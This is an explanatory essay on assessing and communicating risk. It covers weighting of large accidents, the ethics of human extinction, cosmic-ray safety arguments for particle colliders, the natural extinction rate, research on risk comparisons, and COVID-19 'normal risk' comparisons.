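A common way to give large accidents extra weight is to set the harm of an accident that kills N people at N^α, with α greater than one. The result is very sensitive to α. At α = 1.2, a hazard that kills a million people at once every thousand years is 16 times as bad as one that kills 1,000 people singly every year. At α = 2, it is a million times as bad.

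The argument for counting deaths equally is that someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies in a disaster. Suppose a government can either eliminate the second hazard or prevent 10,000 separate deaths a year. Setting α = 1.2 implies that it should eliminate the hazard, even though this saves an average of 9,000 fewer people a year. The families of those 9,000 could reasonably ask why their relatives mattered less, and an analyst who had already counted the disaster's effects on hospitals, communities and survivors would struggle to give them a good answer.

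People seem to dislike large accidents more than their average toll would suggest. The NRC's 1975 study gave the example of air crashes, which get more attention than car accidents. It suggested this might be largely because people assume a disaster is likely if it is possible at all. If so, their aversion comes from misjudging probability, and regulators shouldn't adopt it.

The Lewis review gives a better defense of the public's greater concern about rare disasters. Analysts can easily be wrong about events that have never happened, so it makes sense to doubt very low estimates of their probability. If there is a 99% chance that the official estimate of an accident's rate is right and a 1% chance that the true rate is 1,000 times as high, the expected number of deaths is about 11 times the official figure. This is a good reason to be stricter about rare disasters than about falls, even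 when every death counts equally.

### Accidents as signals

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected calculating an accident's harm from the number of deaths, N. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), they drew on several empirical studies to argue that no function of N was well enough justified, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. An accident in a poorly understood technology can change what people expect from it, even if it kills few people or none, while people learn almost nothing new about driving from another fatal car crash.

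Suppose an official in 1979 is 90% confident that cores melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, and otherwise thinks the rate is once in 1,000. One core then melts in the first 400 reactor-years. That result is about 14 times more likely at the higher rate, so the official's confidence in the lower one should fall from 90% to about 40%. The expected frequency of future melts more than quadruples, even if this one killed nobody. (The initial confidence and the higher rate are invented.)

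This explains why Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths, mattered far more to the nuclear industry than a plane crash that kills 100 people usually matters to airlines. A formula based on N would have given the accident no weight. But the signal is evidence about existing danger. It gives people a reason to raise their estimate of how many people the technology will kill, and perhaps to change how they run it. It does not give them a reason to count each victim more than once. Some of the harm to society from an accident may also come from overreaction, which a regulator might try to reduce by explaining the evidence better.

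### Human extinction

If an event had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, it would give each person a risk of one micromort a year. British regulators call that level of individual risk broadly acceptable. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, far fewer than die on the roads. Many people would still think a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction deserved more attention than 8,000 ordinary deaths a year.

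The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With today's population, the second war would kill only 80 million more people than the first. But it would also prevent every later generation from existing, whereas the survivors of the first could eventually rebuild.

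The size of this extra loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Assuming a constant population of 8 billion and lifespans of 80 years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives if humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years. That is 12,500 times the number of people it killed. If other dangers would probably have ended humanity within about a thousand years, extinction would prevent about 100 billion lives, or 12.5 times the number killed. Preventing these lives is a loss only if they would be worth living on the whole, which some people doubt.

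Other philosophers deny that preventing lives is a loss of this kind. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that making existing people happy is morally good, but creating happy people is morally neutral. On this view, someone who is never born is not a victim, so extinction is roughly as bad as the deaths and suffering of the people alive at the time. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, which would make the absence of future generations good, but not the killing of people who already exist.

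Narveson's view avoids the odd conclusion that people have a duty to have as many happy children as possible. But nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but pain, and it is hard to explain why future people's misery would be a reason not to create them if their happiness is no reason to create them. People who share Narveson's neutrality about new lives can still think extinction is especially bad, because it would end languages, sciences and other projects that people now alive care about and expect others to continue.

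Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). As Parfit had expected, most participants saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that nearly wiped out humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. When the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, more of them agreed with Parfit that the second difference is greater. This suggests that many people rank extinction close to other catastrophes because they weren't thinking about future generations, not because they had rejected the argument about them.

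## Natural rates of global catastrophe as a benchmark

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, so people who want to show that an experiment won't destroy the world often look for a similar natural process. Physicists have done this most carefully for particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light.

### The cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared it might create a black hole, or set off a collapse of the vacuum that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might convert them into strange matter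 until it had consumed the Earth.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to dismiss all three fears. A strangelet disaster, for example, would require four things they thought unlikely: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small strangelets would have to last long enough, the stable kind would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make one.

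They also used an argument that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays, high-energy particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. Suppose each collision of a certain kind has a probability q of starting a disaster, and N such collisions have happened in nature. The chance that none of them started a disaster is about e^(−qN). If qN were 10, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000, so the Moon's survival makes a value that high hard to believe. If we take 1 as the upper limit for qN, then q is at most 1/N, and a collider that makes n similar collisions has a risk of at most n/N.

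Brookhaven expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. Cosmic rays have had about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. Dividing the first number by the second gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^−36 on the risk that RHIC would cause a vacuum collapse.

The limits for strangelets are much weaker. Iron nuclei have collided on the Moon about 10^28 times, but most of those collisions had less energy than RHIC's, and RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are larger. The Moon's survival puts an upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years of between 1 in 50 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautiously physicists allow for these differences.

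### Fast and slow products

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products of the collision fly onward at nearly the speed of light. A collider's beams meet head-on with equal energy, so their products can end up almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, but a slow one might survive and settle into the Earth. The Moon's survival may therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

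Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered natural collisions more like a collider's, which occasionally happen when cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Any slow strangelets they made would stay in the gas between the stars until new stars formed from it, then destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk from RHIC was below 1 in 500 million a year.

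This repair doesn't cover a strangelet that lasts only a little longer than a ten-millionth of a second, which might do damage at RHIC but would decay long before it could end up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered such assumptions far-fetched and based their case on theory. They also pointed out, fairly, that an assumption that invalidates the astronomical limit doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

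The limit also weakens as colliders become more powerful, because cosmic rays of higher energy are rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that it would be about 53,000 times weaker for heavy nuclei at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building. That would raise the limit from 1 in 500 million per year to roughly 1 in 9,400 per year, and they advised improving the argument for that machine.

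Later concern about the LHC was mostly about black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that past cosmic-ray collisions were equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC research programs on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Physicists expect any tiny black holes made in such collisions to evaporate almost instantly. But if they didn't, and had no electric charge, the fast ones made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while the LHC might make a few slow enough to stay.

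Giddings and Mangano closed this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If gravity is strengthened only at distances below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a meter), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. If the strengthening extends beyond about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left.

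Physicists have to repeat such calculations for each more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did so for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### Survivor bias in the cosmic record

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people will always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed. The Earth's long survival is therefore poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

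For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the survival of objects whose destruction need not have prevented us from existing, such as the other planets and very old stars. This doesn't work for a vacuum collapse, which would reach us as soon as we could see it, so they used the date of the Earth's formation. If collapses were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that a planet like ours suffers a natural catastrophe of these kinds less than about once in a billion years. They then assumed that natural events trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which puts the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

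Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's date of formation gives no evidence about disasters, such as asteroid impacts, that can strike only after it has formed. He is right, but Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date for vacuum collapse, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10 on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions. That would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion a year.

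### Small probabilities and expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether the limits for RHIC would be low enough even if they were correct. Dar and colleagues' main limit is 1 in 50 million over ten years. For any one person, that is 0.002 micromorts a year, a five-hundredth of the risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable. For the 6 billion people then alive, the same limit allows up to 120 expected deaths over the ten years. The weakest of Jaffe and colleagues' limits, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000.

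Alvaro De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd" in *New Scientist*. His criticism would be fair if Kent had presented 120 as an estimate of the deaths to expect, because the true risk may well be zero. Kent instead proposed asking whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk was as high as the limit allows. He thought that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so this limit couldn't justify running RHIC without the theoretical arguments.

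Both groups had at first made stronger claims. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. According to Kent, Jaffe and colleagues wrote in the first version of their review that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after he criticized it, and did not say in the revised version what level of risk would be acceptable.

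In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out another weakness in the limits from the Moon. If qN were 1, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. Requiring the usual 95% confidence would roughly triple the limits.

Kent also derived a limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of an event that might kill about five people. For a disaster that kills everyone, the same expected number of deaths implies a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year, and a far lower one if future generations count. The figure is only a rough guide, because the policy limited the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which could number a few people or a few hundred, and a larger group would give a looser limit. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of research. Kent accepts that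 these might justify some risk, but says that physicists would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking and couldn't call it negligible.

The limit on the probability of a vacuum collapse is 2 × 10^−36. Multiplied by the world's population, as Kent proposes, it comes to about 10^−26 expected deaths, which is well within what would be acceptable. For a number that small, the main worry is that the argument behind it might be wrong.

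### Errors in the safety argument

A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over 1 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

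The estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivor bias in its safety case.

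According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black hole disaster at the LHC was below 10^−40. Even if this bound follows from the physics, nobody can be nearly that sure they haven't made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest part of the formula to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%, which they consider too bold to assume without further argument.

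A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence without creating a way to destroy the Earth. If each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster had an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 0.01%. However, a mistake about the underlying physics could make several of them true together, so multiplying the chances may underestimate the risk.

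Additional arguments help if they don't all depend on the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for giving arguments of this kind. The black holes that Giddings and Mangano consider should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth and the Sun would have stopped many of those that cosmic rays made, yet both survive. If the black holes don't keep their charge either, the survival of dense stars still counts against a disaster.

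Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

### The natural rate of human extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our ancestors' survival to estimate how high the risk of extinction from all natural causes together could be. The estimate covers dangers that scientists haven't discovered, because our ancestors were exposed to those too. A list of known dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would omit them.

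If natural causes bring extinction at a constant rate of μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is one in a million if μ is 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, and smaller if μ is higher. The table gives the rates for different starting points.

| Starting point | Years survived | Rate that makes survival 1 in a million | Rate that makes survival 1 in 10 |
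|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

If the rate were 1 in 14,000, people would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. The probability that the rate is that high is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible such a rate was to begin with.

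Survivor bias could affect this result, since only a species that has survived can study its own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to become able to do this. If that ability depends on a single lucky development that could happen at any time, the limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, however rare the development is. The change is small because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that gained the ability would have done so quickly too and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long.

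The bias is severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If every species needed 200,000 years, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, and they could infer nothing about the extinction rate from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. (They give 1 in 200 million, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) The bias would matter only if developing science early were even less likely than that. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they spread through Europe, so the timing doesn't seem to be fixed.

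They also checked the limit against evidence less affected by this bias. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both are well within the limit.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against the idea that unobservable catastrophes bias estimates of natural risk. An example from the philosopher John Leslie makes this view easier to accept. A prisoner who survives a large firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the shooters meant to miss.

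### Adding a risk as large as nature's

The limit of 1 in 14,000 covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons, which our ancestors never faced. The true natural rate could also be far below this limit. If it is 1 in 870,000 per year, a new technology with a 1 in 14,000 annual chance of causing extinction is about 60 times as likely to cause it as natural hazards are.

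Such a technology would expose each person to about 71 micromorts a year, within Britain's limit of 100 for members of the public. Across 8 billion people, that is about 570,000 expected deaths a year.

Even a risk that matched the natural rate would be serious. At a constant natural rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity would last another 870,000 years on average. Adding a second risk of the same size would halve that to 435,000 years.

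Some people involved in safety policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at about 1 in a billion a year, so Dar and colleagues' upper limit of 1 in 500 million for RHIC is slightly too high to show that it passed. He also rejects the test itself, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

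The asteroid test uses the natural rate of catastrophe as a standard for how much risk is acceptable, while the cosmic-ray argument uses natural events as evidence of how large the risk is. If astronomers found that cosmic rays were destroying stars, the case for the safety of colliders would rightly get weaker. If they found that large asteroids hit the Earth ten times as often as they had thought, physicists could run experiments ten times as dangerous under the asteroid test, just as a rise in overdose deaths loosens the US safety goal for reactor accidents.

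The size of a natural risk matters when a technology would reduce it. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids removed a 1 in a billion annual risk of extinction, but had a 1 in 2 billion chance each year of causing extinction by mistakenly sending a harmless asteroid toward the Earth. Building it would halve the total risk of extinction from asteroids, though people would still have reason to look for a safer design.

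## Advice on making risk comparisons and the tests of that advice

A plant manager who stops arguing that a risk is acceptable may still have to explain how large it is. In the late 1980s, a federal right-to-know law was making American chemical companies tell their neighbors more about what they released, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) commissioned a manual to help. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) advised managers on which comparisons to use and which to avoid. Its appendices contain the CMA versions of the risk catalogs discussed earlier. Peter Sandman recalls that the association had wanted these tables most, and that he and his coauthors wrote the rest of the manual to soften them.

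### The five ranks

Covello and colleagues sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, from most to least welcome. The table gives one kind from each rank, with their example, shortened.

| Rank | Kind of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times | The risk is 40% lower than a year ago |
| 2 | Alternative solutions to one problem | The only substitute for this chemical carries 50 times the risk |
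| 3 | One source of a disease and all its sources | Emissions would raise the town's yearly lung cancer cases from 500 to 500.15 |
| 4 | Two specific causes of one disease | Emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | The emissions are less dangerous than your drive to this meeting |

In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, Covello and colleagues explain that low-ranked comparisons strain trust the most, because listeners suspect the speaker of deciding for them whether the risk is acceptable. When a manager compares the risk of emissions to the risk of driving, people may take the manager to mean that they must find the emissions more acceptable than driving, and that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Covello and colleagues call this a false argument.

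The ranking is therefore a prediction about how listeners will react, and a comparison can rank high but be of little use in a decision. Residents who learn that a risk has fallen by 40% still don't know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Comparisons of a risk with its benefits are only in the fourth rank, although nobody can judge an option without knowing its benefits. Covello and colleagues put them there because residents may hear talk of tax revenue as a bribe and of lost jobs as blackmail.

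The comparison with natural radon ranks above the comparison with driving to the meeting because radon and the emissions cause the same disease. It ranks no higher partly because people distinguish natural from man-made risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared its proposed emissions limit with natural radiation and with cancer deaths from all causes. The first comparison would presumably also belong in the fourth rank, and the second in the third.

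Covello and colleagues advised that a manager who had to compare unrelated risks should first give a disclaimer, saying that the comparison was meant only to put the size of the risk in context and admitting that it compared apples and oranges.

They also warned that the data behind comparisons are often poor, and their own examples illustrate the problem. Most concern an imaginary plant that makes ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize instruments. In the scenario, the risk is 0.007 extra cancers a year among 3,500 residents, or 2 in a million per resident. Several of the sample statements give the same figure for 70 years instead of one, which understates the risk by a factor of 70. Another equates the risk with spending four hours in Denver, but on Wilson's figures a risk of 2 in a million corresponds to about four months there.

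### Tests of the ranking

The manual's ranking was based on experience, not experiments. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups to judge 14 of the manual's sample statements, one for each kind of comparison. Participants imagined that a friend who managed the ethylene oxide plant wanted advice on a talk to local residents. They rated each statement on seven measures, including how clear it was and whether it would build trust. Ratings on none of the measures correlated with the manual's ranking, and participants rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well.

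The study had only 14 statements, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a weak tendency in the predicted direction. But Covello and colleagues had warned that comparisons at the bottom of their list could provoke outrage, and an effect that strong should have been visible.

Paul Slovic, who had helped write the manual, found the results surprising. He and his colleagues accepted that criticism of unrelated comparisons might have been misplaced, but noted that the scenario was calm. They expected these comparisons to do relatively worse with more hostile audiences.

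Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection, tested the ranking in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). He gave the same statements to over 200 New Jersey residents. Some read the original scenario. Others read one in which the plant was in their own town, residents were in dispute with it, and the manager was a stranger. The predicted order did not hold in either scenario. It also did not hold among people who said the scenario made them angry, or among those who lived near industry or often worried about pollution.

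Over half the ratings were positive, and people differed so much in their rankings that Johnson doubted whether any single order could be right. A manager who picks the comparison with the best average rating will still irritate some of the audience.

These ratings show how people feel about hearing a comparison, but not whether it is a good reason to accept the risk, since people may like a bad argument or resent a good one.

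### Whether the disclaimer made the difference

The leading explanation for the success of the unrelated comparison is its disclaimer. The manager claimed only to be giving some perspective on the size of the risk, and did not say that residents should accept it. Roth and colleagues suggested this explanation, and Slovic and colleagues considered it critical.

If this explanation is right, an explicit claim of acceptability should make a comparison less welcome. In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) tested this on 303 New Jersey residents, using revised versions of ten of the statements. For some participants, each comparison ended with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The claim did not lower the ratings. Participants who never saw it were just as likely to think the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the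 risk.

This is fairly strong evidence against the explanation. People seem to assume that a factory manager who compares risks wants them to accept the factory, whether or not the manager says so. A disclaimer may do little to change that, and stating the aim may even seem more honest. Johnson's summary for his department, *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (2003), reports that the claim increased trust in the speaker.

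The claim may still do harm in a dispute. Participants who read about a conflict and saw the claim found the factory's risk less acceptable than participants who read the calm scenario. That result doesn't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the conflict.

Johnson also ran two focus groups with 22 people in all. Without prompting, participants complained about comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. They were uneasy or hostile toward comparisons about decisions that a company or government would make, because they felt they had no control over those decisions. They did want comparisons for their own decisions, such as whether to drink tap or bottled water.

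Johnson considers it possible that people react better to an unrelated comparison on paper than at a public meeting, but says the evidence is scanty and anecdotal. Most of the stories about outraged audiences come from large public meetings, which a questionnaire about an imaginary dispute can't reproduce. A manager about to face an angry meeting therefore has some reason to leave out such a comparison, though that reason rests on anecdotes and two small focus groups.

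### Sandman's checklist and Johnson's advice

Sandman later wrote that research had not confirmed all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions." He maintains that the warning against the worst comparisons still holds, especially for audiences who are already upset. He uses "hazard" for how much harm a risk is likely to do and "outrage" for people's response to its other features, such as whether they chose it. In these terms, the driving comparison fails because it compares a risk that causes a lot of outrage with one that causes very little. The focus groups support this view better than the surveys do.

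In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Sandman (1993) offers a checklist of nine questions instead of a ranking. Speakers can use it to check whether they are sure of the data for both risks, whether the comparator is more natural, voluntary or familiar than the risk under discussion, and whether the comparison seems to preempt the decision about acceptability. They can also check whether they have admitted their own stake, and whether they would find the comparison useful or irritating if the risk concerned them.

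Another question on the list is whether the speaker has included any risks smaller than the one under discussion. This is a good test of motive, because someone who only wants to convey the size of a risk has no reason to leave out smaller ones. Including them also gives the audience a better idea of that size. In the earlier invented example, the plant's emissions carried a risk of 0.1 micromorts a year. The manager could say that this is a fifth of the average American's risk from lightning, but about 15 times the risk of living within 20 miles of a nuclear plant, on Wilson's figures.

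Johnson advised his department not to make comparisons the center of its message, because people care much more about what someone is doing to reduce a risk than about how large it is. His participants responded particularly well to promises to keep looking for reductions. Some of the manual's sample statements included such promises, which may have raised those statements' ratings regardless of the comparisons they contained. Johnson also suggested that officials who call a risk acceptable should present this as the agency's judgment and add that individuals may disagree.

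### COVID-19 and a year of normal risk

In March 2020 the statistician David Spiegelhalter noticed that the estimated risk of dying from a COVID-19 infection rose with age in much the same way as the risk of dying from anything else. For adults over 20, catching the virus added roughly as much risk of death as they would normally face in a year at their age. Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, checked this against total deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London had estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would infect about 80% of people in Britain and kill 510,000. At that rate, infecting everyone would kill about 637,500 people, which is close to the 616,000 or so who die in the United Kingdom in a normal year.

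Spiegelhalter later used the same method for the risk of both catching the virus and dying. The figures below cover England and Wales for 16 weeks, or 112 days, in the spring of 2020.

| Age | Died with COVID-19 | Equivalent days of normal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 1 in 2.4 million | 2 |
| 25–34 | 1 in 62,000 | 11 |
| 45–54 | 1 in 6,300 | 22 |
| 65–74 | 1 in 807 | 31 |
| 90 and over | 1 in 49 | 36 |

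Among people aged 65 to 74, for example, 7,319 died with COVID-19 over 112 days, a period in which about 26,617 would normally have died of all causes. The virus therefore added about 28% to their normal risk for that period, which is equal to 31 days of normal risk.

The comparator changes with the reader's age, which makes it more informative than a single figure for driving. But it doesn't show how much the absolute risk varies with age. People over 90 were nearly 1,300 times as likely to die with COVID-19 as people aged 25 to 34, yet their figure in days is only about three times as large.

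Infection roughly doubled people's annual risk, but some who heard that the risk from infection was about the same as their annual risk thought that infection added nothing to it. Two equal risks combine in the same way as two years of exposure, so someone with a normal risk of 1% would have a total risk of 1.99%. For a very frail person with a normal risk of 60%, the total would be 84% rather than double, since risk cannot exceed 100%.

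Journalists also confused the risk of dying once infected with the risk of catching the virus and then dying. The Winton Centre's *COVID*, a post from the Cambridge group that Spiegelhalter chaired, describes an official analysis that found ethnic minorities in Britain were about twice as likely to die from COVID-19. Part of that difference could have come from a higher chance of infection, but BBC News reported that minorities were 90% more likely to die if they became seriously ill.

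The figures are also averages, and much of the risk falls on people who are already ill. Most healthy people have a much lower risk than the average for their age, both from COVID-19 and from everything else. Spiegelhalter thinks the ratio of these two risks may still be roughly right for healthy people.

The oncologist Sundar (2020) objected in *“Normal” risk and dangers of covid-19* that people respond more to anecdotes than to data, and that they are not usually aware of normal risk. If they aren't, comparing a risk to normal risk has the same weakness as comparing it to the risk from peanut butter, since many readers don't know how large either one is.

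The comparison also leaves out societal risk. In an expert comment on the individual and population risk of COVID-19, Spiegelhalter said that a year's worth of deaths within a few weeks or months would be like a month's rain falling in a day. The comparison could help a young adult keep their personal risk in proportion, but it was not an argument against controlling the epidemic.

*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* (2021) quotes Spiegelhalter's estimate that people over 55 experienced about five weeks of extra risk, in a passage meant to put the pandemic's numbers in perspective. But that estimate came from a period when Britain was under lockdown, so it can't show how much risk there would have been without restrictions.

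### Comparing people instead of hazards

In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), Freeman, Kerr and colleagues used interviews and surveys of 5,520 people to look for risk comparisons that people in Britain would find more helpful. Seven of the eight interviewees who discussed a comparison with seasonal flu found it useful, but five of six saw accidental injuries as irrelevant. Interviewees rarely mentioned numbers unless prompted, and tended to express high and low risks by describing people, such as someone old or someone in good health.

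Freeman and colleagues tried showing the COVID-19 risks of people of various ages and states of health, and participants liked this best. But such descriptions can influence people more than the numbers do. In one experiment, participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old with diabetes and a heart condition higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old, although the second risk was 200 times as large.

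The Winton Centre's *Communicating personal risk from COVID-19* recommends comparing a person's risk with other people's. It calls comparisons with other everyday risks slightly less helpful, perhaps because people have little sense of how large those risks are or see them as different in kind. This advice agrees more closely with the 1988 ranking than the ethylene oxide studies did, since Covello and colleagues also preferred comparisons within one hazard to comparisons between unrelated ones. Dryhurst and Freeman (2022) ask in *Communicating risks* whether the same approach would work for earthquake forecasts, with residents comparing the chance of an earthquake in their area with the chance in cities they know.

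Comparisons between causes of death are still in use. The US National Cancer Institute's website, Know Your Chances, helps people compare the risks of different diseases. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* (2023) criticizes a television program for announcing 52,000 new cases of thyroid cancer a year without saying out of how many people, and gives the chance as 0.2%. In a population of about 330 million, 52,000 cases is a chance of about 0.016%, so the paper's figure overstates the risk more than tenfold.

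## Experiments on whether comparisons reassure people

The tests of the 1988 manual asked people what they thought of a comparison. To find out whether comparisons reassure people, researchers have to show one to some participants and not to others, then compare the groups' views of the hazard. After the plant manager's talk, a neighbor might understand better how small the risk is, feel less threatened by it, or become willing to accept the plant, and any one of these can happen without the others.

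### The asbestos trial

Slovic and colleagues recruited 117 people through an advertisement in a community newspaper to act as jurors in their mock trial. All the jurors read about the dangers of asbestos and were told that three years at the school carried a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. One group received no other information. The second group also saw the table of everyday risks and read the testimony of the company's expert. The third group saw the same material as the second, then read a reply from the school's expert. Jurors rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and decided whether the company was guilty of exposing people to an unreasonable risk.

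| What jurors read | Number of jurors | Average risk rating | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Risk figure and comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Risk figure, comparisons and criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons clearly lowered the risk ratings. The evidence that they affected verdicts is weaker because it depends on few guilty votes. About eight jurors in the second group voted guilty, compared with the roughly 15 expected at the first group's rate. Slovic and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test on the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.07.

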